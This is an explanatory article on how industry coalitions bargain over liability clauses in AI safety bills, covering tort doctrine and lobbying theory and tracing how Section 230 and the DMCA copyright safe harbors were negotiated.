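# How industry coalitions shape the liability terms of AI safety legislation

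## What liability terms are and who bargains over them

Liability terms are the clauses of a law that set who is legally responsible for a harm, to whom, by what standard, and up to what amount. They appear in laws on medicine, nuclear power and the internet, and since 2024 legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress have bargained over them in AI safety bills. Most of these bills concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and catastrophic risk, which the bills usually define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The companies that would have to pay under these terms try to influence the wording, often as part of an industry coalition. Such a coalition consists of companies, investors and trade groups that act together on a bill, whether or not they have formally organized.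 Similar coalitions bargained over two US internet laws of the 1990s, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998).

Bargaining over liability terms starts from existing tort law, the rules by which courts make people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause. A person injured by an AI system can sue under these rules even where no AI statute applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures made most of it, case by case. It compensates injured people, deters harmful conduct and sometimes punishes it. An AI bill can add to these rules, restate them or remove some of them. A clause that looks generous to injured people may therefore give them no new rights, and a bill that doesn't mention lawsuits may leave all their existing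 rights to sue in place.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is a common ground for a tort suit. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable company would have taken. The plaintiff, the person suing, must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes in a way the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give an AI example in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Researchers at a company test a new model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines would have to show that the company's containment fell short of what a careful developer would have used, and that this worm caused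 the damage.

When courts judge whether a company took reasonable care, they treat violating a safety statute or departing from standards that other companies follow as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance is weaker evidence in a company's favor, and a jury may still find that one that obeyed every regulation should have done more.

Under strict liability, a person or company can be liable for an injury even if they were careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbor who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. The neighbor pays for the injury however careful he was, because the activity is uncommon and dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for treating frontier AI development the same way. Product liability, a related body of law, covers companies that sell defective goods. The injured person must prove that the product was defective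 and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. In practice, product liability is only partly strict, because some of its tests in some states come close to asking whether the company took reasonable care.

The law is partly unsettled on which of these rules governs AI. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product, and courts hesitate to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous. But negligence covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent may have no negligence claim, even if the developer was careless.

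Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether to move from negligence to strict liability. Weil argues that negligence fails where the danger is least understood, because if nobody knows how to prevent a model's unexpected behavior, a court cannot name the precaution that the developer skipped. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release of such a model negligent in itself, and that he found no case in which a developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's behavior was impossible to predict. He objects to strict liability because a developer that must pay for all the harm its model does, but collects only part of the benefit, has reason to withhold useful functions, such as frank answers about safe doses of a medicine.

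### The clauses a bill can vary

A bill can hold developers to reasonable care or to strict liability. It can also list specific duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or securing it against theft, so that courts have less to decide about what a careful developer would do.

The next variable is the trigger. Damages come after harm, while pre-harm enforcement is the power to penalize or stop a company for unsafe practices before anyone gets hurt, for example by fining a developer that skipped a required test. One reason to want this power is that people who cannot see what a company did will struggle to prove later that it did too little, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the practices of frontier developers as often highly opaque.

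A private right of action lets injured people, not only officials, sue under the statute. Without one, enforcement usually falls to a state attorney general, who has limited staff and must choose among many possible cases. Injured people can still bring ordinary negligence suits unless a clause bars or displaces those suits.

Penalty caps limit what officials can collect, per violation or in total. Legislatures can also cap what juries award to repay a loss, compensate for pain and suffering, or punish the defendant. These limits have a long political history. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes how strict liability spread from the 1960s, making it substantially easier for people to recover for injuries from defective products, and how, in the 1980s, many states began to pass "tort reform" laws that restricted such recovery. Van der Merwe and colleagues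 note that industry and other interest groups have long taken part in campaigns for such laws.

Some clauses protect the company more directly. A rebuttable presumption treats a company as having been careful unless the other side proves otherwise. A safe harbor protects a company from liability only if it meets stated conditions, such as following a published standard or passing an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that examines a developer's safety measures. Immunity bars suits whether or not the company was careful, apart from listed exceptions. People blur these terms in political argument, and a safe harbor with a very easy condition works much like immunity.

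Supporters of a safe harbor argue that regulation and lawsuits together may burden innovation too heavily, so a company that has satisfied the regulator should not also be sued over the same conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues take this argument seriously but warn that a protected company has less reason to do more than the safe harbor's conditions require, and that in a young field those conditions may lock in early, poor safety practices. They consider broad, unconditional immunity for frontier developers ill-advised.

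Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can override state liability terms. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, which the federal statute states explicitly, from implied preemption, where courts infer Congress's intent from the law's structure and purpose. Because tort law is mostly state law, a broadly preemptive federal statute can bar negligence suits without mentioning negligence. A savings clause lists the state laws or lawsuits that preemption leaves in force. Its effect depends greatly on its exact wording, according to a Duke University guide (2022), so lobbyists on both sides will bargain over that wording for weeks.

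### One precaution under different rules

Suppose that a developer's model has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected loss is $5 million a year (0.005 × $1 billion). A precaution that costs $1 million a year would halve the chance and prevent $2.5 million in expected loss a year, so it is worth buying from the public's point of view. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of the loss it expects to bear.

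| The company's position | Expected yearly payout without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Buys it for $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm, whatever its care | $5,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 | Yes |
| Pays at most a $1 million penalty after harm | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | No |
| Has protection from all suits and penalties once it files a safety plan | $0 | $0 | $0 | Only if the plan requires it |
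| Has $300 million in assets, strict liability | $1,500,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 | No |
| Has $300 million in assets, negligence | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 | Yes |

If the penalty is capped, the precaution is worth buying only when the cap is at least $400 million, since a quarter of one percent of $400 million is $1 million, the cost of the precaution. If officials can fine a company for lacking the precaution before any harm occurs, a $5 million fine with a one-in-four chance of detection has an expected cost of $1.25 million a year, so the company buys the precaution. A modest penalty imposed before any harm can therefore give a company a stronger incentive to take precautions than a large one imposed afterward. For a company that files a safety plan, the incentive depends on what the plan must contain and whether anyone checks.

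Low odds of winning in court have the same effect as a cap. If the company owes damages in principle but injured people can prove their case only one time in four, the precaution's expected saving is $625,000 and the company does not buy it. The saving also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1% rather than 0.5% expects to save only $500,000. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underrate the danger. Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. The example also leaves out reputation and managers' own wish to avoid disaster, which would lead some companies to buy the precaution anyway.

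The last two rows show a limit on liability that comes from a company's assets rather than from a statute. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzes how companies behave when the harm they might cause exceeds what they own. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings a $100,000 liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. Shavell's larger example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses and spends too little on its safety. In the table, a company with $300 million does not buy a precaution that a richer company would buy, because bankruptcy caps its losses.

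Shavell also found that negligence preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability does in this situation. Under strict liability a precaution only lowers the chance of having to pay, while proper care removes the liability entirely under negligence. In Shavell's model, proper care is the level that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss. Here that means buying the precaution, since $1 million for the precaution plus a $2.5 million expected loss is less than the $5 million expected loss without it. A company needs $400 million in assets before the precaution is worth buying under strict liability, but only $200 million under negligence. The negligence figure assumes that the court recognizes the right precaution, which is a large assumption with AI.

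Ramakrishnan applies the point to extremely large harms. In the example, a developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

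Insurance does not easily fill the gap. Shavell showed that a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have borne, so he may rationally go without. Shavell (2005) examined a different remedy, a minimum amount of assets that anyone entering a risky activity must hold. Legislatures can also make insurance compulsory, as Congress did for civilian nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, though insurers usually want a cap on what they might owe. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that damages alone are not enough for the largest harms and that safety rules that apply before harm occurs must supplement them.

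### How a bill changes on its way to becoming law

Liability terms can change at every stage of a bill. A legislator introduces the bill, but an outside organization may have supplied the first draft, and companies and advocates try to see the text while it is still private. Changes at that stage are easy to make and mostly leave no public trace.

The bill then goes to one or more committees, which hear witnesses and vote on amendments. A committee chair can ask for changes in exchange for a hearing or a vote, or let the bill die without one. Bills that create a right to sue commonly go to a judiciary committee, and bills that cost the state money also go to a fiscal committee, so opponents get more than one chance to weaken or stop a bill. On the floor, where the whole chamber votes, the sponsor may give up a private right of action or accept a lower cap to win the last few votes.

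Most US legislatures have two chambers, and both must pass the same text. If the second chamber amends the bill, the first can accept the changes, or a conference committee with members from both can write a compromise. A conference committee can restore a clause that one chamber removed. It often works late in the session, with few people in the room and little time before the final vote.

The governor, or the president for a federal bill, signs or vetoes the bill the legislature passes. Legislatures can override a veto, usually by a supermajority, but seldom do, so the governor's staff can bargain over the text beforehand by hinting at a veto. Governors in some states have other ways to change a bill. New York governors often sign a bill after the legislature agrees to amend it in the next session, and lawyers there call these changes chapter amendments. An Illinois governor can return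 a bill and recommend specific changes to its wording.

Comparing successive versions of a bill shows what changed and when, but rarely who asked for the change. Letters to committees and public testimony, where they exist, are better evidence of that. Lobbyists and their clients must also file disclosure reports on their spending and the issues and bills they lobbied on, but these reports usually do not list individual clauses.

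### Who takes part, and who organizes easily

Frontier developers lobby both directly and through trade groups that represent many companies, such as TechNet or the Chamber of Progress. A trade group spreads the cost of lobbying among its members and can oppose a bill that a member would rather not oppose under its own name. Members' interests sometimes differ. A developer with billions in revenue can afford an audit that would strain a startup, and investors with stakes in many startups may fight a clause that the largest company accepts.

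Trial lawyers oppose industry on many liability clauses. They represent injured people, usually for a share of the award, so they gain from a private right of action and lose from caps and immunity. Public-interest groups are non-profits that lobby for consumers, children or others at risk, rather than for paying business members. The two groups often want the same clause for different reasons, and they can disagree when a bill's sponsor offers to drop the right to sue in exchange for stronger inspection.

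These participants are not equally able to organize. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all of them are rational and all would gain. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no visible difference to the outcome, and that person benefits whether or not they contribute. So nobody contributes unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward for taking part. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify paying for the effort alone.

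Suppose a cap on damages moves $400 million in expected cost from five companies to the 40 million residents of a state. Each company gains $80 million and each resident loses $10. A single company could spend $2 million lobbying for the cap and still gain $78 million if it passed, even if the other four contributed nothing. Few residents would learn that the cap existed, and almost none would spend an afternoon at the state capitol over $10.

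Olson thought this explained why business groups dominated among lobbies. Industries tend to contain few firms, while consumers and workers number in the millions. He cited an index of groups registered under the federal lobbying law in the late 1940s, in which 825 of 1,247 represented business. He also cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. The political scientist David Truman held that politicians respect unorganized groups because such groups would organize if someone harmed them badly enough. Olson replied that serious harm to a large group still gives no single member a reason to contribute to a response.

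Later research only partly supports Olson. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, a study of US industries published about forty years later, found that more concentrated industries were more likely to have politically active associations. Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle (2014), in *Lobbying and the collective action problem*, judged the empirical support for that pattern very thin and objected that almost all the tests used American data. Gunnar Trumbull goes further, according to Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), arguing that weak and diffuse groups have a paradoxical political advantage. But the first two works compare industries with one another, whereas a fight over an AI bill sets an industry against a much larger public, where Olson's theory predicts the greatest imbalance. His theory concerns who will take part, so it does not establish regulatory capture, in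 which an industry shifts the law or agency governing it from the public interest towards its own.

Some groups get around this problem. Olson argued that large unions usually need some form of compulsory membership to survive, and that the American Medical Association attracts doctors largely through services such as malpractice defense and technical journals. Both can then also lobby. A public-interest group can instead rely on a few foundations or rich donors to pay for staff that millions of beneficiaries would never fund. Trial lawyers have a concentrated stake that can stand in for the scattered interests of victims, but only where there are victims to represent. Families have already sued over suicides they blame on chatbots, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no plaintiffs yet, so lawyers who work for a share of the award have less to gain from spending time on a bill about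 it.

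## 1995 to 1996: how Section 230 came to protect online services

Section 230 is a 1996 federal statute that bars most lawsuits against websites and other online services over what their users post. Before Congress passed it, courts decided such cases by rules they had made for print. A newspaper, as a publisher, was as liable as the author for a defamatory article, meaning a false one that damages someone's reputation. A bookstore or newsstand, as a distributor, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know what the item contained. *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (Kosseff, 2023) connects the distributor rule to a 1959 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Los Angeles ordinance against selling obscene books, which applied even if the bookseller had not read them. The Court reasoned that booksellers under such a law would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would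 lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones.

### Two rulings on bulletin boards

In the early 1990s, subscribers to dial-up services such as CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL) posted far more material than any newsstand could carry. The first test of the services' liability for such material was *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a defamation suit over a newsletter a third party had posted on a CompuServe forum. A federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe because it exercised too little editorial control to be a publisher and there was no evidence that it knew or had reason to know of the statements.

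Prodigy billed itself as the family-friendly service, with detailed content rules, hired moderators and software that screened for offensive material (Kosseff, 2019, *What's in a Name?*). When an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of securities fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In May 1995, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York trial judge refused to treat the service as a distributor. He held that Prodigy had consciously chosen to control content and so had opened itself to greater liability than services that made no such choice.

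Suppose that two services each carry 10,000 messages a day, and one message on each is defamatory. The service that reads nothing is a distributor, liable only if someone alerts it to the message. The service that deletes fifty obscene messages but misses the defamatory one is treated as the publisher of everything it left up. A lawyer would advise either company not to moderate. *Stratton Oakmont* was a trial court ruling that other courts were free to reject, but it drew national press coverage. A lawyer for AOL said she hoped services would not have to choose between monitoring their boards and assuming liability for what users wrote.

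### Companies and civil-liberties groups against the Exon bill

The ruling came while Congress was rewriting telecommunications law for the first time in six decades. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted to use the rewrite to keep online pornography from children. His Communications Decency Act, introduced on February 1, 1995, proposed criminal penalties for sending indecent material to minors. The original version covered the services that transmitted the material as well as the people who posted it.

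The companies had started to organize before that. *Truth, Justice, and a Little Bit of Sex Chat*, a chapter of the company history *aol.com*, describes a meeting in late 1994, just after an earlier Exon proposal died. AOL, CompuServe and Microsoft's planned online network were represented at the meeting, which was held at the office of Prodigy's outside counsel. William Burrington attended for a trade group, the Interactive Services Association. AOL soon hired him to handle legislation, and he later organized weekly industry strategy meetings at Washington law firms. AOL had a good deal to lose because chat took up about a quarter of its members' hours, members paid by the hour, and the company had decided not to police private chat rooms.

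The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a new non-profit devoted to civil liberties online, brought these companies together with advocates. Its February briefing, *Senator Exon Introduces Online Indecency Legislation* (1995), describes a coalition of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), People For the American Way and the Media Access Project with the telecommunications, online and computer industries. CDT also convened the Interactive Working Group, which had been working since January, according to the Senate testimony of CDT's director, Jerry Berman (1995). In March Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat and Exon's main opponent, asked the group to explore alternatives. In June CDT made the industry's case itself, arguing that liability for users' content was a major business risk.

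The allies disagreed about tactics. CDT and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another online civil-liberties group, thought it was a mistake to negotiate with Exon at all, because courts would strike down a plainly unconstitutional bill. AOL couldn't wait for a court ruling. In February, Berman brought Exon's aide a letter against the bill, signed by dozens of organizations and companies. The aide checked off AOL, Prodigy, CompuServe and the other companies that had already come to work on the wording, which left only the civil-liberties groups unchecked.

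The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1995) reported early that year that negotiators were looking for wording that would not hold the networks accountable. Those talks led to a redraft in March, in which Exon relieved services of responsibility for content they did not produce. Anti-pornography activists, one of whom thought Exon had been "hoodwinked", then pushed the bill back towards its stricter form. Even so, the version the Senate adopted on June 14, by 84 votes to 16, contained four new defenses. The Justice Department complained that they would make it harder to prosecute a service that knowingly profited from obscenity. The companies had therefore asked for, and partly won, protection from liability for their users' material before anyone introduced the bill that became Section 230. That protection covered criminal charges, but not libel suits like Stratton Oakmont's.

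### The Cox-Wyden bill in the House

Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had agreed over lunch to look for issues so new that neither party had a fixed position. On June 30, 1995, they introduced the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, H.R. 1978. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's copy of the bill has two main operative parts. One protects services from being treated as publishers of other people's information and from liability for blocking offensive material in good faith. The other denies the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) any authority over the internet's content or economics.

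Civil-liberties groups reviewed the bill after its introduction. EFF reported that it was lending its expertise, as were the ACLU, CDT, EPIC and People For the American Way, although many people thought the bill was not yet "all there". In an alert to supporters, the ACLU (1995) called the bill's approach far preferable to Exon's but complained of "genuine problems" that the sponsors had promised to fix and hadn't. EFF's archive index, *Internet Censorship Legislation & Regulation*, also lists an August 3 letter to the House from the Commercial Internet eXchange, a trade group of internet providers, in support of the bill.

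The House took up the bill on August 4 as an amendment to its own telecommunications bill. No committee had held a hearing on it. The Congressional Record (1995) shows the chairman asking twice whether any member wanted the ten minutes set aside for opponents. Nobody did, so Wyden used the time for more supporters to speak. Cox told the House that the amendment would protect anyone who took steps to screen out offensive material, and that the country did not want a "Federal Computer Commission". Representative Zoe Lofgren compared suing a service over its users' messages to blaming the mailman for the contents of a plain brown envelope. The debate fills less than four pages of the Record, and the House approved the amendment 420 to 4.

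Cox (2020) calls that vote a resounding rebuke to Exon and writes that the House then passed its telecommunications bill without Exon's measure. The ACLU's *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995), an alert sent the same day as the vote, contradicts the second claim. At 9:10 that morning the House had adopted a package of some forty unrelated changes, one of which made it a crime to send minors "patently offensive" sexual material by computer. The ACLU thought most members had voted for the package for other reasons. Still, because the House approved both the Exon-like crime and the Cox-Wyden protection within three hours, the 420 votes for Cox-Wyden are weak evidence of what members thought of Exon's approach.

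### What the conference committee changed

The House and Senate bills went to a conference committee. On December 5 civil-liberties groups, regional internet providers and producers of entertainment and journalism sent the House conferees a joint letter, preserved by EPIC (1995), urging them to reject every proposal to censor online communication. The conferees kept both measures. Cox explains that 84 senators had voted for Exon's amendment and that their negotiators would not let them be accused of reversing themselves on pornography, so in what he calls "logrolling at its best," each chamber accepted the other's text.

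Some critics of the law, including Senator Josh Hawley, have since argued that immunity was granted in exchange for Exon's restrictions. Cox is right that he and Wyden wrote their measure as an alternative to Exon's, but the conferees did make that trade.

They also altered the Cox-Wyden text. Kosseff identifies four changes.

| Subject | Bill as introduced, June 1995 | Law as signed, February 1996 |
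|---|---|---|
| Whose information | Information provided by "an" information content provider | Information provided by "another" information content provider |
| Layout of the protections | One subsection | Separate clauses for publisher status and for blocking |
| FCC | No authority over internet content or economics | Provision deleted |
| State law | States may enforce laws consistent with the section | Same, plus a bar on suits and liability under inconsistent state or local law |

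The last two changes mattered most. In Kosseff's reading, they shifted the bill's focus from limiting regulation to limiting lawsuits. The 214-page conference report, which Goldman reproduces in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, calls the changes "minor modifications" and covers the whole section in three paragraphs. It states that the section's purpose is to overrule *Stratton Oakmont* and similar decisions. Neither the report nor any other known record shows why the FCC provision was dropped or who proposed the sentence that bars state suits.

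Members of Congress had larger industries than online services to think about. During the August debate, Representative Marcy Kaptur put into the record a study by the watchdog group Common Cause, which counted $39.6 million in political contributions over ten years from the industries fighting over the telecommunications bill. These included local telephone companies, long-distance companies, broadcasters and cable operators, but not online services.

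President Clinton signed the act on February 8, 1996. Civil-liberties groups challenged Exon's provisions in court the same day, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of them for violating free speech. The Cox-Wyden text survived, so the services kept the liability protection they had gained in the trade.

### The text, clause by clause

Clause (c)(1) provides that nobody may treat a provider or user of an interactive computer service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another information content provider. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a customer falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant poisoned him, the owner can sue the customer but not the site. If the site's staff added the false claim themselves, the site is also a content provider and loses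 its protection for that review.

The clause mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, so it could be read as leaving the newsstand rule in place. On that reading, a service that ignored a warning about a defamatory post could still be liable. Courts rejected this reading, starting with *Zeran v. America Online* (1997).

Clause (c)(2) protects services and users from civil liability when they act in good faith to restrict access to material that they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material. It also protects them when they give others the means to block it, such as the filtering software that Cox and Wyden wanted parents to use. Because the test is what the service itself considers objectionable, a user whose post is removed can contest little except whether the service acted in good faith.

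The exceptions are now in subsection (e). Federal criminal law applies in full, so federal prosecutors can charge a service over obscenity or the sexual exploitation of children. There is no such exception for state criminal law. Cox argues that a state could otherwise defeat the federal policy by putting its platform liability rules in its criminal code. Section 230 also leaves intellectual property law untouched, so copyright owners could still sue and online services had to bargain with them separately. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but nobody may sue under an inconsistent one. Since defamation and negligence are matters of state tort law, this bars most of the claims an injured person would bring.

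Protection under (c)(1) does not depend on how a service behaves. The service need not moderate, answer complaints, identify an anonymous author or take reasonable care. The only standard of conduct in either protection is the good faith required for removals. Although the heading refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking, and the conference report to parents and objectionable material, a service that screens nothing gets the same protection under (c)(1) as one that employs a thousand moderators. The law is therefore an immunity rather than a safe harbor, which would have required something in return, such as removing a defamatory post after a complaint. Cox and Wyden expected customers to provide the pressure to moderate, since they could leave a service they found too coarse or too strict.

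### Whose bill it was

Cox rejects the idea that the technology industry lobbied for Section 230, calling it a "creation myth." He writes that he read about the Prodigy case in the news and that "No company or lobbyist contacted me." He adds that he and Wyden heard nothing from the leading online services, including Prodigy and CompuServe, throughout the process. Kosseff, who spent more than two years researching the law, describes a larger role for companies. In *What's in a Name?* he writes that CDT worked on drafting the bill with the two sponsors, technology companies and civil-liberties groups. In his book *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*, excerpted in a Portland newspaper (2019), he also writes that the sponsors worked on the bill with companies and advocates.

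The surviving documents fit parts of both accounts. The AOL history confirms that the industry was trying to start "counterlegislation" in the spring of 1995, but the bill it describes is Leahy's, which would only have ordered a Justice Department study of blocking tools. The history doesn't connect Burrington with Cox or Wyden. Kosseff traces many of the Cox-Wyden bill's findings to a report that CDT organized, probably the Interactive Working Group's *Parental Empowerment, Child Protection, & Free Speech* (1995). That report is dated July 24, more than three weeks after the bill appeared with the findings already in it. The sponsors may have seen a draft, or the report may have borrowed from the bill.

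Cox's claim is harder to accept for the weeks after June 30. The archive that holds the working group's report files it with a press release about Cox and Wyden demonstrating blocking technologies. On July 26 Prodigy issued a release headed "Supported by Its Competitors and in Congress", which quoted the two sponsors criticizing the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling. A week later the trade group sent its letter to the House. These documents show that companies publicly backed the bill while Congress was considering it, and that CDT gave them a way to take part without lobbying Cox themselves. They don't show that any company wrote a clause, and Cox may well have begun drafting without a call from anyone.

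Companies supported the clause because they wanted to avoid paying for their users' libels. Civil-liberties groups supported it because they feared that a service facing such suits would delete lawful speech to be safe. The Supreme Court had raised a similar concern about booksellers in 1959. Kosseff found little evidence that any interest group opposed the bill or even criticized it much, which he attributes to the industry's small size.

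The organized groups on the other side of the Exon fight, such as Enough Is Enough and the Family Research Council, wanted criminal penalties for pornography. They did not campaign for people defamed or harassed by a user to be able to sue the service. The plaintiff everyone had in mind was Stratton Oakmont, whose founder, Jordan Belfort, was later convicted of securities fraud. People with better claims were scattered, and most did not yet know they would have a claim. Olson would expect nobody in that position to organize. One such person, a 15-year-old stalking victim, did testify before the Senate Judiciary Committee on July 24, 1995, alongside Burrington, Berman and a witness from Enough Is Enough, according to the *CDT report on Senate and House hearings on Online Pornography* (1995). The hearing was about a different bill, which would have added criminal penalties for online pornography.

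## 1995 to 1998: how the copyright safe harbors were negotiated

Even after Section 230, online services still faced copyright suits over the songs, pictures and software that users copied. The law favored copyright owners. Copyright liability is strict, so someone who makes an unauthorized copy infringes even if they did not know the work was protected. A company can also be liable for copies it did not make. It commits contributory infringement if it knowingly helps someone else infringe, and vicarious infringement if it profits directly from infringement it could have controlled.

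### The White Paper and the Netcom ruling

The Clinton administration set out its position on online services in a 1995 report known as the White Paper. A working group under Bruce Lehman, the Commissioner of Patents and Trademarks, had published a draft in 1994. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998), more than 150 people and organizations submitted over 1,500 pages of comments on that draft. The White Paper argued that a computer legally makes a copy whenever it holds a work in memory, even briefly, and that online services should get no exemption from the ordinary rules.

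The law professor Jessica Litman described a consequence of this in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act at 22*, her 2020 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. If someone emails an infringing file and it passes through computers in Indiana, California, North Carolina and New York, the operator of each computer has made an illegal copy, even though none of them could have known what the file contained.

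Litman attended many of the hearings and spoke with lobbyists on both sides. She recalls that telephone companies at first could not believe that copyright owners were serious about holding services strictly liable for infringing files they unknowingly carried or hosted. Once they saw that the owners were, they asked Congress to rule out such liability. The owners' lobbyists conceded that no court had imposed it and insisted that they did not want to sue. But they wanted to keep the threat, because they thought that without it the services would not help them find and block infringing material.

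In September 1995 Senators Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, and Patrick Leahy, who had opposed Exon's indecency bill, introduced a bill based on the White Paper. House members introduced an identical one the next day. Libraries, online services, telephone companies, electronics manufacturers, civil-liberties groups and legal scholars all objected. In May 1996 William Burrington, who had organized the industry's meetings on the Exon bill, testified for AOL that a service could not tell whether a user's file was infringing.

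By then a federal court in California had disagreed with the White Paper. *Where the Netcom Yardstick Comes up Short* (Croman, 2005) describes the case, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich had posted works by L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, to an internet discussion group. He posted them through a small bulletin board that got its connection from Netcom, then one of the largest access providers in the country. Netcom's computers automatically copied the posts, passed them on to other computers and kept them for eleven days. The copyright holder complained to Netcom and sued after Netcom did nothing.

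The judge held that Netcom had not infringed directly, because its system had only made automatic copies of what a customer sent. He also rejected the claim of vicarious infringement. But he ruled that Netcom could be liable for contributory infringement, since it had left the posts up after learning about them. Under this approach, a service may be liable if it ignores a credible complaint, but not if it knows nothing about the infringement.

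Lee Hollaar argues in Digital Law Online's *Congress Codifies the Decisions* that copyright owners became willing to compromise once *Netcom* was generally accepted, because they could no longer expect online services to pay for their users' infringement. The services also wanted a statute, because other courts were free to reject *Netcom* and the ruling left open how much proof a complaint needed before a service had to act on it.

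In 1996, Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, oversaw talks between the two sides that settled some points but few of the main ones. A second round that summer, under the Patent and Trademark Office, settled none of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee blamed the bill's failure largely on these disputes.

### What the 1996 treaties gave the services to trade

With the bill stalled, the administration and the copyright industries pressed for an international treaty. In December 1996 a conference of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, adopted two treaties. The draft of the copyright treaty defined reproduction to include temporary copies, which would have written the White Paper's theory into international law. The delegates deleted that article because it was too controversial. They kept a requirement that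 each country provide "adequate legal protection" against people who break the technical locks, such as encryption and passwords, that copyright owners put on their works.

To join the treaties, the United States needed a new law protecting digital locks on copyrighted works. Film studios, record labels and software publishers wanted a broad one and told Congress that they would not put their works online without it. This let telephone companies and online services demand limits on their own liability in return for their support. *Safe Harbors Under the Digital Milennium Copyright Act* (Scott, 2012) quotes Litman's book, which describes the copyright owners realizing that the legislation "could not move without a solution" to the liability problem.

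In *Professor Jessica Litman's answers to written questions*, a reply to senators after the 2020 hearing, Litman writes that the telephone companies had a larger economic footprint than the core copyright industries in 1998. She writes that this let them insist that Congress pass the safe harbors at the same time as the copyright industries' bill. Members of Congress refused to pass either proposal without the other.

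### The 1997 bills and hearings

On July 17, 1997, Representative Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the House copyright subcommittee, introduced a bill limiting online services' liability. Twelve days later he introduced the administration's treaty bill, which Hatch introduced in the Senate. On September 3 Senator John Ashcroft, a Missouri Republican, introduced a rival bill that combined treaty provisions with limits on liability and changes that libraries and educators wanted.

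The Senate committee held a hearing the next day. Its six witnesses came from the film studios' and record labels' trade groups, the software company Novell, AOL, the U.S. Telephone Association and Georgetown University's law library. Roy Neel of the Telephone Association gave a hypothetical example of why a carrier could not police its network. Paul McCartney asks the company to stop someone sending "Yesterday" over the internet, and it does so. Half an hour later, Michael Jackson calls to say that he sold the rights to AOL. Neel concluded that the copyright owner should have to identify the infringement first, and most removals under the final law work that way.

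Later that month, Coble's subcommittee heard 23 witnesses from outside government over two days. They included Johnny Cash, who appeared with the head of the record labels' trade group, and a lawyer for Prodigy. Three of the 23 spoke for universities, libraries or the Digital Future Coalition, an alliance of library, scholarly, consumer and electronics groups that wanted to protect lawful uses of copyrighted works. Gary Shapiro spoke for the Home Recording Rights Coalition, which defended home taping, but he was also president of the electronics manufacturers' trade group.

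### Hatch's talks

Hatch and Leahy had told the parties in September to settle by the end of the year. The parties did not, and in January 1998 Hatch began his own negotiations from a draft he had written. He had unusual control over copyright bills. After the Republicans won the Senate, he had abolished its copyright subcommittee, so the bills went straight to the full committee he chaired, according to William Patry's *Copyright Law and Practice* on Digital Law Online.

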